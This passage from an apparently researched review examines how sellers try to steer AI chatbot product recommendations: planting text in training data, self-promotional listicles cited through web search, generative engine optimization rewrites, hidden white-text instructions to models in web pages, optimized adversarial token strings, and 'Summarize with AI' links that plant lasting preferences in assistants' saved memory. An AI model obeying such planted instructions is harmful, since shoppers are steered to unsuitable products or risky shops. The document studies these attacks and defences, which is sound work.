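Experiments with false facts also suggest that a claim can be harder to plant than a trigger. Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents per claim, even in a concentrated mixture. When they used 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000 but kept the amount of training fixed, the model believed the more plausible claims about as often, but its rate of belief in one implausible claim fell from 80% to 50%. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Qwen3-8B believed 8%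 of false facts after training on one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500.

### Campaigns aimed at training data

Some marketers openly want their clients' brands in training data. The web analytics company Similarweb describes the goal of "LLM seeding" as "Brand Memory", meaning that a model recommends a brand even when it does not search the web. The marketing agency Seer Interactive has a guide to getting a brand into ChatGPT's training data that advises, among other things, seeking coverage in respected publications. Much of this is conventional public relations, now aimed at language models. These pages show what marketers are trying to do, but they are not evidence that it works.

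No published study appears to show that a commercial campaign has changed the weights of a deployed model. Reported successes generally involve web search or don't separate its effects from those of training. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes Chinese agencies that publish promotional articles in bulk so that chatbots will mention their clients. In one case, some chatbots recommended a smart wristband that didn't exist. China's internet regulator has made "AI data poisoning" an enforcement target, but people use the term for both planted search results and planted training data. Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told the newspaper that it is important to distinguish the two, and that manipulation is hard to reproduce because an answer may be wrong one day and normal the next.

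*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that moderators of a biohacking forum on Reddit banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement after sellers had covertly promoted their products there. The moderators said companies were targeting the forum because AI search engines increasingly use Reddit. Another Reddit group, with 46,000 followers, tries to poison AI models for non-commercial reasons. The success described in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) was a false death report in DuckDuckGo's AI search summary, which again doesn't show that any model's weights changed.

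The absence of a proven case is weak evidence that none exists, because outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports no evidence that political disinformation campaigns specifically intend to influence models' training. It suggests that large, varied datasets may make models resistant, but acknowledges that secrecy about training data makes this hard to check.

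Coordinated text can enter the training data of commercial models even if nobody intended it to, as probably happened with the Chinese state news that Waight and colleagues studied. Promotional articles could enter the same way. A seller may publish a hundred of them to influence search answers this month, and a crawler may save them for a model that a developer trains next year. Lian warns of a "synthetic consensus", in which models retrieve and later train on many machine-written pages that seem to agree but come from one source.

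### Telling training from web search

Timing is often the best clue to whether a tool got planted text from its training data or from a web search. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week of researchers posting about it, although posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. A developer is unlikely to crawl, filter and train on new pages that quickly, so the tools almost certainly found the posts through web search.

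A change in the weights would appear only in a model version trained after the campaign began. It would persist with web search off and after the planted pages were deleted. To test for such a change, a researcher could put the same questions to an older and a newer version of a model, both without web search. Without answers from before the campaign, the researcher could mistake a model's existing preference for the result of the campaign. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), which studied invented claims on subjects with no competing text, recorded ChatGPT's answers before publishing any pages.

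The researcher should also track rival brands that ran no campaign, because a new version may recommend different brands for many reasons, including new assistant training. Even if only the promoted brand were recommended more often, the model could have learned from the genuine reviews and forum threads that follow a successful product launch. Stronger evidence would be a distinctive detail that appears only in the planted pages, such as an invented feature of the mattress. If the new version mentioned that detail unprompted with web search off and the old one never did, the planted text probably entered its training data, though this wouldn't prove that the text made the model recommend the mattress.

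Developers could measure the effect much more directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers add varying amounts of harmless backdoors to large training runs and check which ones remain at the end of training. Developers could do the same with preferences between pairs of invented brands, adding different amounts of competing text about each pair to test how far the arithmetic for the two mattresses holds in a full-sized model.

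## Self-promotional pages in answers that use web search

Sellers who don't want to wait for a new model can target web search instead. Software companies often do this by publishing self-promotional listicles. The format suits search because the title can repeat the exact question a buyer asks, such as which help desk software is best.

### From the question to the recommendation

A chatbot that can search the web may still answer without searching. Minuttia × Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study*, released in October 2026, put 18,084 questions about software to Google Search and five AI systems. When the question asked for alternatives to a product, between 55% and 100% of answers cited web pages, depending on the platform. Answers without citations may have come from the model's training data.

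If the chatbot searches, the model writes one or more queries. It can add brands that the user never mentioned, as GPT-5.5 did with popular travel brands in Italy, and the search engine will then return more pages about those brands. In the software study, 71% of ChatGPT's searches named exactly one product. The researchers built their questions from a list of brands, so this figure alone isn't evidence that the model supplied product names from memory. But ChatGPT also tended to add words that people use when evaluating a purchase, and when it restricted a search to a single website, 92% of the time it chose a vendor's. The query can therefore favour sellers' pages before the model has read any results.

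The pages that the search engine then returns can differ a lot from what a person would see on Google. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) compared the websites that four AI systems cited with those in Google's top ten results, using 1,000 requests such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones". The average overlap, measured as the share of all websites on either list that appeared on both, ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity. A vendor's page can therefore influence an answer without ranking near the top of Google.

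According to Minuttia × Convex Works, Perplexity typically found 20 pages and cited nine. Whether it cited a page depended more on the page's position in the search results and its useful editorial features than on promotional language.

Finally, the model writes an answer based on the retrieved text and what it remembers. Chen and colleagues measured the role of memory in a separate experiment with GPT-4o. They gave it a question and excerpts from web pages, then asked for a ranking. For well-known products, an average of 16% of the names in the rankings appeared in none of the excerpts, so GPT-4o must have added them from memory. In questions about SUVs, Honda was missing from the excerpts only 3% of the time, compared with 58% for Cadillac and 73% for Infiniti.

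They also swapped the names of two competitors throughout the excerpts, so that each received the other's praise. The swap moved names in the ranking by an average of 2.60 places for popular subjects such as SUVs, and 4.63 for niche ones such as family lawyers in Toronto. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o relies on memory for famous names and on the excerpts for obscure ones. This is plausible, but the swap is weak evidence for it, because shuffling the excerpts alone moved names by 2.30 and 4.15 places. Most of the movement could therefore be instability in the rankings.

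### How often vendors' own lists appear

*Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized*, a June 2026 Atlantic article by Will Oremus, brought the practice to a wider audience. According to *Major Brands Engineer AI Chatbot Recommendations Through Self-Promotional Content*, a summary of the article by the marketing agency Truelogic, Shopify had published at least 60 lists naming itself the top e-commerce platform, and ChatGPT cited them when recommending such platforms. The project-management software company ClickUp had published nearly 300 lists of this kind, and the design company Figma at least six. A Figma spokesperson told The Atlantic that its lists help people understand what the product does and how it compares with others.

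Most of the counts come from companies that sell marketing services or software for tracking brands in AI answers. Minuttia is a marketing agency, Peec AI sells search analytics, and Scrunch sells a service for improving a brand's visibility in AI search. Their studies are themselves commercial text, since they could bring each company customers. The companies also benefit when businesses worry about what chatbots say, so they have a reason to present the subject as important, whatever a particular study finds.

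Wells (2026), in *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, used Peec AI's data on 232,000 citations from December 2025 to February 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds*, reports Scrunch's analysis of about 10,000 web addresses that AI assistants cited in May and June 2026. The results look inconsistent because their percentages are shares of different totals.

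| Study | Share that was self-promotional | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Minuttia × Convex Works | 34–47% | Listicles that the platforms cited for software questions |
| Scrunch | About 30% | Comparison and evaluation pages that assistants cited |
| Scrunch | About 10% | All the cited pages that Scrunch could classify |
| Wells | About 11% | Citations in a sample of the listicles that platforms retrieved most |

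Scrunch's two figures describe the same pages, but one compares them with other comparison pages and the other with everything. Wells's figure may be lower than Minuttia's because Wells looked each week at the thousand listicles that each platform retrieved most. Vendors' lists generally come from smaller sites, and the 20 most-cited vendors in the Minuttia study received only 6% of the citations, so a sample of the most-retrieved lists would miss many of them. Wells also used questions without brand names, whereas Minuttia started from brands.

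In the Minuttia study, 87% of the self-promotional listicles ranked the vendor first, and only 16% clearly disclosed that the publisher was the vendor. The share of cited listicles that were self-promotional ranged from 12% to 76% across software categories.

The share of citations that go to such lists also varies by platform and can change over time. Wells found that self-promotional lists received 3.6% of citations in ChatGPT, 10.3% in Google's AI Mode and 10.4% in Perplexity, with no sustained decline over the 12 weeks. *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (Allsopp, 2025), a study by the SEO software company Ahrefs, found that "best X" lists of all kinds were the most prominent type of page among ChatGPT's sources. But Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports that listicle citations fell 30% in one month in ChatGPT, while they held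 steady or rose in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results.

These studies mostly concern software, where vendors write many of the comparisons. For consumer electronics, Chen and colleagues found that media and review sites supplied 59% to 86% of the AI systems' citations on questions such as which budget headphones are best. Company websites supplied most of the citations (52% to 68%) only when the user wanted to buy a specific product. The researchers call the media and review sites independent, but the category can include publishers who earn affiliate commissions. Someone asking about mattresses probably gets more affiliate reviews and fewer vendors' lists than someone asking about help desk software.

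### Cited but not recommended

A chatbot can cite a vendor's list without recommending the vendor. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, the SEO consultant Ray (2026) tracked 100 "best software" queries in Google's AI Overviews on three dates between April and June 2026. The overviews cited 323 self-promotional listicles, but in 224 cases (69%) they didn't recommend the company that wrote the list. For "best help desk software", Google cited lists by Pylon and Crisp but recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, which appeared on both lists.

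Ray believes Google changed how it treats these lists. The analysis has no comparable figures from before April, so it can't show a change in recommendations. It also doesn't show that the lists hurt their authors, since Google might have left Pylon out anyway.

Scrunch kept the question, brand and assistant the same, and compared answers that cited the brand's list with answers that did not. According to Rijo, the assistant recommended the brand in about 4% of answers without the citation and 7% with it. The share that mentioned the brand at all rose from 19% to 39%. Because each comparison involves the same brand and assistant, what the model learned in training can't easily explain the difference.

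A brand that is becoming more popular for other reasons might receive both more citations and more recommendations. To check for this, Scrunch set aside every answer that cited the list and split the remaining answers by whether the assistant cited it later. A later citation can't affect an earlier answer, but there was still a gap about a quarter to a third as large as the original. Subtracting it leaves a gain of around two percentage points. Even this may be too high, because an assistant that is about to name a brand for some other reason might add the brand's own page as a source.

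*Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)* (Makosiewicz, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ahrefs placed 34 pages on five websites. The pages promoted either the company's software or Ahrefs Evolve, its new conference. Ahrefs collected 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot between February and May 2026. It tracked the results with a tool it sells, which was one of the products the pages promoted.

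The pages seem to have helped the conference appear in more answers. After Ahrefs published them, the conference appeared in 72 combinations of assistant and question where it had been absent during the six days before publication. In 82% of these cases, the answer cited one of the new pages. Answers that newly mentioned the established Ahrefs brand cited one only 6% of the time, because other websites already wrote about the brand. There was no similar conference without promotional pages for comparison, so some of the new mentions might have come from other publicity.

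The gains were also uneven and often temporary. The conference appeared in 66.4% of answers about the best SEO conferences but only 15.8% of those about marketing conferences. About a quarter of the time, an assistant cited a page once for a question and never again. Between its first and last citation, a page typically appeared on only one in three of the days Ahrefs checked.

### How a list can help both its author and a rival

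The three studies seem to disagree about whether self-promotion works because they measure different things. Ray's 31% success rate is closer to Scrunch's figure for mentions than to its 7% for recommendations, because Ray counted any brand the overview named as a pick. Scrunch classified the wording more strictly and found that the assistant recommended nobody in 63.9% of answers that cited a vendor's list.

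| Whose page the answer cited | Answers that named the brand | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendors (Ray) | 31%, as a pick | None |
| Vendors that rank themselves first (Scrunch) | 39% | 19% without the citation |
| New conference (Makosiewicz) | 57% | 26% when the assistant found the page but didn't cite it |
| Established Ahrefs brand (Makosiewicz) | 89% | 85% when the assistant found the page but didn't cite it |

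A self-promotional list can double its author's chance of being mentioned and still leave the author out of most answers. An established brand has less to gain because assistants usually name it anyway. A little-known company or event that fits the question well, such as an SEO company's conference in a list of SEO conferences, may gain more.

Rivals can benefit even if the model takes every list at face value. Suppose five small help desk companies each publish a list with themselves first and Zendesk second, and none mentions the other four. If a chatbot retrieves all five lists, Zendesk has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5 and each small company has 0.2, so Zendesk is the best-supported choice although no list puts it first. In *Stop Boosting Your Competitors*, Penn (2026) makes a similar argument about the combined effect of vendors' lists. This effect could produce Ray's pattern without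 any penalty from Google.

The model's training could produce the same pattern, since Zendesk is also the company most likely to appear in its training data. Ray found that the brands Google recommended generally had more links and mentions elsewhere on the web than the ones it left out, which fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers could give a model the five lists with invented names in place of the real ones. If the model still picked the company ranked second on every list, that would show the lists alone can produce the pattern.

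None of this shows that Pylon's list led Google to recommend Zendesk more often. A brand that appears in nearly every answer can't be recommended much more often. Finding out would require comparing how often Google recommends Zendesk with and without Pylon's list among the pages it retrieves.

### Field tests with invented claims

Tests with invented facts avoid the problem of existing reputation. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote a blog post falsely presenting himself as a champion hot-dog eater. According to Futurism, ChatGPT then repeated the claim to other users. Germain described the test in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI - and it only took 20 minutes*. It showed how little effort this can take but didn't measure how often it works. Hardly any other page could have covered Germain's hot-dog eating, so the search engine had nothing to return that contradicted the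 post.

The same explanation fits the October 2026 paper that Southern covered. Within a week, AI search tools cited an invented concept, which had no competing pages. The posts on other topics mostly failed, presumably because they had to displace or outweigh what others had written.

ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a test by the marketing agency Fractl in which AI models recommended a fictional company. The highest rate was 100% of runs. When the researchers asked the same question twice, about half of the suggested brands changed, so a single answer is poor evidence of what a chatbot usually recommends.

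Some chatbots are harder to fool than others. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Ahrefs invented a brand called Xarumei and asked chatbots questions with false premises, such as why everyone was praising it. In the first phase, two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of 56 questions correctly. Perplexity failed about 40%, sometimes confusing Xarumei with the similarly named phone maker Xiaomi. Gemini often declined to treat Xarumei as real because it found no trace of the brand.

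Gemini did worse with a planted page that corrected some of the lies about Xarumei and added new ones. PPC Land reports that Gemini rejected a false claim about the location of the brand's workshop, then repeated an equally false one that placed it in Portland, Oregon. PPC Land attributes this to the credibility the page gained by debunking other claims. If that is right, models might be more likely to repeat claims from a self-promotional review that admits a few faults than from one that admits none, but this is a single example about a brand with no real record to check.

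### Risky shops

A chatbot can also recommend a good brand but send the buyer to the wrong seller. Podqi, which sells companies protection against counterfeits, tested three chatbots in September 2026 and found a risky site in about 9% of 6,795 answers, according to Antipov (2026) in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. The risky sites included impersonators, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses that a scammer could take over.

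Podqi counted a risky site even when the chatbot warned against it. Landymore reports that 57% of the answers containing such sites recommended them, 34% listed them without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. In one case, Perplexity described an unrelated website as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its products were genuine.

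The risk was about twice as high for small brands as for well-known ones. It was also higher for questions about international delivery and regional websites, where 16% of answers contained a risky address. Some answers listed regional shops for brands that have none. Scammers have less competition in these cases because fewer genuine pages mention a small brand's shop, and no genuine page describes a regional shop that doesn't exist.

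A model that gives an abandoned address may have learned it in training, while the shop was still open, or retrieved an old page through search that links to it. Podqi wrote the questions itself, so the test doesn't show how many real shoppers visit such sites or lose money. The rate fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, although both rounds took place in the same month.

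## Generative engine optimization attacks and their measured effects

Once a chatbot's search retrieves a seller's page, the page's wording may affect whether the chatbot recommends the product. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term generative engine optimization (GEO) for rewriting web content so that it features more prominently in AI-written answers. Estimates of how well this works range from almost no effect to an increase of 83 percentage points in how often a model puts an unsuitable product in its top three. Much of the disagreement comes from studies testing quite different kinds of rewriting.

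### From clearer writing to instructions for the model

GEO methods range from ordinary good writing to deception:

| Kind of change | Example for a mattress page |
|---|---|
| Clearer presentation of true facts | Moving the return fee from a footnote to the first paragraph |
| Added statistics, quotations or references | Citing a laboratory's measurement of how much the foam sags |
| Unsupported claims, or silence about a flaw | Making the seller's own page look like an independent buying guide |
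| Text addressed to the model | Hiding a line that tells chatbots to rank the mattress first |

The first kind is harmless and the last is plainly an attack. Added statistics could be either, depending on whether they are true. Aggarwal and colleagues had a language model rewrite web pages. In one of their examples, the new version of a page about robots at work includes an unsourced claim that robotic involvement rose by 70% in a decade.

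Researchers often call milder methods "white-hat", but these methods can still be dishonest. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any fixed style of rewriting by a language model without access to the ranking system, so adding an invented statistic could count as white-hat.

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) discusses a harder case. If someone searches for "the best and cheapest smartphone", a language model is likely to recommend a shop that claims to sell exactly that, even if the claim is false. Conventional SEO encourages sellers to match the words people search for, so a ban on matching the query would also prohibit a lot of accepted practice.

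*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a rewrite as an attack if it is meant to promote a product that suits the user less well than another on the list, or that fails one of the user's requirements. This definition fits the harm to shoppers better than a list of forbidden techniques, but nobody can apply it by reading the page alone, because it depends on what the user asked for and what else is on sale.

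### More words in the answer

Aggarwal and colleagues wanted to measure how much of an answer comes from a given page. Their main measure counts the words in the sentences that cite the page and gives earlier sentences more weight:

visibility = Σ (words in sentence × e^(−position / number of sentences)) / total words

The sum covers only the sentences that cite the page, and the page's score is that sum as a percentage of the total for all pages in the answer. If an answer has five sentences of equal length and each cites a different page, the page cited first scores 29% and the page cited last scores 13%.

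"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" tested nine rewriting methods on 1,000 queries. For each query, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote an answer from the top five Google results, one of which the researchers had rewritten. An unchanged page had an average visibility of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2% and improving fluency to 24.7%. Stuffing the page with keywords lowered it to 17.7%. The widely quoted improvement of "up to 40%" is the relative increase from 19.3% to 27.2%, a difference of about eight percentage points.

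In a smaller test with Perplexity, quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%. *Beyond SEO* (2025) also found gains on similar measures, using 50 queries and a different rewriting model.

We can learn little about shopping from these results, because about 80% of the benchmark's queries were requests for information and only 10% were about completing a transaction. Visibility also doesn't imply a recommendation, since a chatbot could write three sentences about why a mattress is a poor choice.

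### The first attacks on product rankings

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave Llama-2 descriptions of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked it for an affordable one. They added a string of tokens to one description to make the model start its answer with that machine's name. An algorithm searched for a string that lowered the model's loss on this answer, without changing the model's weights.

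The resulting string looked like gibberish, but after 100 rounds of optimization, it made a $199 machine that the model had almost never recommended into its first choice. When the researchers shuffled the order of the products, however, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of trials. For a cheaper machine, shuffling meant that the string lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. The strings became much more reliable when the researchers also shuffled the products during optimization.

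The algorithm needs access to a model's weights, which a seller doesn't have for most commercial chatbots. A string optimized on one model sometimes works on another, but Nimase and colleagues found that this type of attack is fragile even on the model it was designed for. They optimized strings using Llama-3.1-8B's weights, then tested them on the same model with different ranking instructions. On average, strings made with Kumar and Lakkaraju's method moved a product up by about a tenth of a place in a list of ten.

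Nestaas and colleagues attacked commercial systems without access to their weights. They published web pages for invented products, some with hidden instructions to the model in tiny white text. When Bing Copilot chose between real cameras and an invented one, it recommended the invented one 34.0% of the time without the hidden text and 59.4% with it, about the same as the rate for the real cameras (57.9%).

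An instruction on one page could also promote a different page, although this worked at most 25% of the time on Bing. In 80% of the successful cases, Bing's answer didn't mention the page containing the instruction, so a user would probably not have found it.

Most of the test questions told the chatbot to look on the researchers' own website, because their pages ranked too low to appear otherwise. For one test without this instruction, the researchers added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked well, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. The footnote often led Bing Copilot and Perplexity not to cite the laboratory's main website, even though it was the top search result. Perplexity and OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni also described the GitHub page as the most reliable source. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and began working on protections,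 so the 2024 success rates may not apply to current systems.

### Unsuitable products in the top three

SafeGEO, released by Wen and colleagues in June 2026, measures whether rewriting harms the shopper. It has 600 requests for six kinds of product, including baby monitors, air purifiers and office chairs. Each request includes requirements, such as a maximum price. The researchers used ChatGPT's shopping feature to collect about 20 candidate products per request, along with web pages about them, and replaced the product and company names with invented ones.

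For each request, they chose three products that were not among the best matches and usually had a specific flaw, such as costing too much. They rewrote one seller's page about one of these products and left the other pages truthful. They tested 22 variants of the attack, including eight "realistic" ones that imitated pages a seller might publish, such as a buyer's guide or a comparison.

The comparison page used the same template but stated the flaw truthfully. The table shows averages for the eight realistic variants.

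| Model | Target in top three, truthful page | Target in top three, attack | First choice breaks a requirement, truthful page | First choice breaks a requirement, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 16.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 24.2% | 83.7% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% | 41.1% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% | 23.0% | 73.4% |

The largest increase in top-three placement was 83.2 percentage points, for Devstral, from a variant that combined every technique. The largest increase in broken requirements was 63.8 points, for Qwen, from a comparison that left out the flaw. Even without an attack, the models' first choice broke a requirement in 17% to 41% of cases. The attacks rarely removed the good options, though. Gemma's top three still included at least one of the best matches 67.9% of the time, compared with 71.2% with the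 truthful page, so a shopper who checked all three products might still choose well.

The researchers also tested each technique alone. The table shows how often the unsuitable product reached the top three.

| Technique | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the flaw | 68.9% | 55.3% |
| Making the product more prominent, for example with question-and-answer formatting | 62.5% | 72.8% |
| Adding language that sounds like evidence | 52.2% | 49.2% |
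| Presenting the seller's text as independent | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Falsely claiming that the product meets the requirement | 44.8% | 66.0% |
| Adding praise that is irrelevant to the request | 42.2% | 28.8% |
| Giving instructions to the model | 19.2% | 21.7% |
| None (truthful page) | 3.4% | 8.1% |

On Gemma, omitting the flaw worked better than lying about it. Instructions to the model were the least effective technique on both models, but the test prompt had told the models to ignore instructions in web pages. Such instructions might work better on a chatbot without that warning.

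The wording used to carry out a technique also strongly affects the result. Two of the variants combined prominent formatting with instructions to the model. The one built for diagnosis got the product into Gemma's top three 20.6% of the time, and the one written as a realistic source did so 76.3% of the time. The ranking of techniques in the table may therefore depend partly on how well the researchers' language model carried out each one.

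The models' input included evidence against the product. In one case, an office chair cost more than the shopper's budget, and Gemma ranked it 15th when the seller's page was truthful. With the rewritten page, Gemma ranked it first, even though its notes identified the page as seller-controlled. In general, Gemma often missed the flaw after an attack, but when it recognised the flaw, it still ranked the product in the top three 58.6% of the time.

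The invented names may have made the attacks more effective, because the models couldn't fall back on their usual preference for familiar brands.

### Why other studies find much smaller effects

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that most rewriting does little to raise a text's rank. It tested methods from Aggarwal and colleagues, plus two new ones, on more than 1,900 queries about retail products, video games, books, news and other subjects. With GPT-4o-mini, only three of more than fifty combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain. The largest gain, 0.36 places, came from adding a summary for language models at the top of a retail product's description. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method produced a significant gain, and every method lowered the average rank of retail products.

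Nimase and colleagues' benchmark, released in May 2026, compares 15 methods on 729 products and other items. It is unrelated to Aggarwal and colleagues' set of queries, which has almost the same name. The strongest method used a language model to propose additions to a description, tested them on the ranking system and developed the best ones further. It raised the share of items that Llama-3.1-8B ranked first from 9% to 32%. Rewriting descriptions without feedback from the ranking system also helped, but usually less.

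The next table compares four of the same rewriting methods across the three studies. The last column converts the published scores into places in a list of ten.

| Method | Aggarwal: visibility (19.3% if unchanged) | Puerto: places gained, retail, GPT-4o-mini | Nimase: places gained, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 27.2% | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| References | 24.6% | −0.01 | 0.63 |
| Statistics | 25.2% | −0.07 | 0.43 |
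| Authoritative tone | 21.3% | 0.11 | 0.43 |

Puerto and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Aggarwal and colleagues to the measure, because a chatbot can write more about a page without ranking it higher. That is a good explanation. Their claim that the earlier results support theirs after adjusting for position is less convincing. The adjustment lowers the scores of changed and unchanged pages alike, so the relative gain from quotations barely falls, from 43% to 41%. The adjusted score also still rises when the chatbot writes more about a page, so it can't show whether the page ranked higher.

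Puerto and Nimase both measured rank and used the same model, so neither the measure nor the model explains why they disagree. The requests may be part of the reason. Puerto and colleagues used real Amazon searches for retail products, while Nimase and colleagues asked only for a type of product. If a user asks only for "a blender", the model has little to judge by except how the descriptions are written.

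Technical details of the test can also greatly change an attack's measured effect. Nimase and colleagues scored one method's attack texts with its developers' evaluation script and then with their own. The texts and the model were the same, but the average gain fell from 25% of the distance between last and first place to 5%.

The difference between honest and misleading rewrites probably explains most of the gap between SafeGEO's results and the weaker ones. In SafeGEO, the truthful page moved the unsuitable product into the top three hardly more often than the original page did, and in Monaco and colleagues' experiment, rewrites that kept the facts barely changed a page's rank. SafeGEO's large effects came from pages that hid a flaw or made a product look better supported than it was. A page for a mattress that already meets every requirement has no such flaw to hide. SafeGEO's targets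 also had more room to rise, because most of them deserved a low rank.

All these benchmarks give the model the rewritten page, so they don't measure whether a search would find it. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most GEO research keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed in this way. If a search finds the page once in twenty attempts, a gain of 60 percentage points after retrieval adds three points overall.

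A page's position in the retrieved text also matters. In Puerto and colleagues' tests, putting a retail product first in GPT-4o-mini's input raised its ranking by 2.77 places, far more than any rewrite did. The SafeGEO attacks put the seller's product in DeepSeek's top three 75.9% of the time when the seller's page came first and 58.4% when it came last. With only five pages in the input, the rate was 99.3%. This suggests that a dishonest page is most dangerous when a chatbot's input contains few others.

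A rewrite that leads a chatbot to rank a page higher may make the page harder to find. Nimase and colleagues also tested a cross-encoder, a model that search systems can use to order results by how well they match a query. Adding quotations improved an item's rank with all four language models but lowered it with the cross-encoder.

### Recommendations planted in an assistant's saved notes

Companies have tried to influence assistants with instructions that users don't notice. Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, written to give the assistants a lasting preference. The companies, which Microsoft describes as real businesses rather than criminals, worked in finance, health, legal services and other industries, and one sold security products.

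The method relies on a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some assistants save notes about a user between conversations, so the instruction could affect an answer weeks later. The most aggressive prompts were meant to make the assistant store whole passages of marketing copy. Free tools create these buttons, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to grow a site's presence in AI answers.

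Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many assistants saved the instruction or went on to recommend the company. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft also sells the security software it recommends for finding these links.

Unlike the web page attacks, this method delivers the instruction as if the user had written it, so a warning to ignore instructions in retrieved pages wouldn't necessarily stop it. It also makes it harder to trace a recommendation to training data, because the saved notes remain when web search is turned off. A tester would need to clear them or use a new account before concluding that a preference came from the model's weights.

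Other commercial practices resemble the milder techniques in SafeGEO. Most of the self-promotional software lists in the Minuttia study didn't clearly disclose who had published them, and Amerisleep had review sites that looked independent well before chatbots gave shopping advice. Sellers may have written such pages for human readers or search engines, so the pages alone don't show that sellers intended to manipulate a language model.

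### When every seller optimizes

Most experiments change one page and leave competing pages unchanged. The gains can't all last if every seller does the same. SafeGEO has about 20 products per request, so the average product can't reach the top three more than about 15% of the time, however well the sellers write.

Puerto and colleagues increased the share of sellers who used the two most effective rewriting methods. The average gain shrank as more sellers joined in, and approached zero when all of them did. Sellers still have a reason to take part, because one who stops while the others continue may fall behind. They could all end up paying for rewrites that barely change the ranking.

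Aggarwal and colleagues found that when every page added references, the visibility of the page that ranked fifth on Google rose by 115.1%, while that of the top page fell by 30.3%. They suggest that GEO could help small businesses compete with large ones. But a low-ranking page may start with very little visibility, so a small absolute gain can be a large percentage increase. Small businesses would also have to keep up with larger competitors that can afford to test many versions of a page.

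Hidden instructions can leave all the sellers worse off. Suppose a chatbot recommends each of two equally good mattresses in 50% of its answers. If one maker hides an instruction in its page, its share rises to 80% and its rival's falls to 10%. If both do it, the chatbot treats both pages as less reliable and recommends each mattress only 30% of the time. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each maker does better by attacking whatever the other does (80% instead of 50%, or 30% instead of 10%), yet both would be better off if neither attacked.

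Nestaas and colleagues tested four competing products on Bing and Perplexity and found that a seller always gained by joining the attack, but as more sellers joined, the chatbots recommended all the products less often. Claude 3 Opus, which they used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks.

The shopper's interests differ from the sellers'. If every mattress maker states dimensions and return fees more clearly, the makers may gain no advantage over each other, but the chatbot has better information. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) therefore measures the usefulness of the whole answer as well as the visibility of each page. But sellers may also lose out by being candid. A maker who admits that a mattress is unsuitable for heavy sleepers helps those shoppers avoid it, but SafeGEO suggests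 that deleting the admission could be one of the most effective ways to get the mattress recommended to them.

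## Defences and disclosure rules

A company that runs a chatbot can control which pages its model reads during a web search and how much the model relies on each, but it can't force a mattress maker to admit that its mattress is unsuitable for heavy sleepers. Filters on the training corpus don't help here, because pages retrieved through web search never pass through them.

### How GEO Defender works

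*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes GEO Defender, a defence against pages rewritten to attract citations without changing the facts. It is meant for systems that retrieve ten pages, use a small model called a reranker to choose the best five, and have a large model write an answer from them. The defence doesn't change the large model's weights, so it also works with commercial models.

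The first stage changes the reranker. Li and colleagues trained a small add-on using an original web page, a rewritten version of it, and another relevant page on the same query. A standard formula converts the reranker's scores into shares that add up to 100% for the whole list. Training looks at how the add-on changes each page's share:

r(page) = ln (share with the add-on / share without it)

The training rewards the add-on when the original has a higher *r* than the rewritten version, and also when the other relevant page does. A further term penalises any difference in *r* between these two honest pages, so the add-on can't succeed by promoting just one. If each honest page's share doubles, both have an *r* of 0.69 and there is no penalty. If the rewritten page's share halves, its *r* is −0.69.

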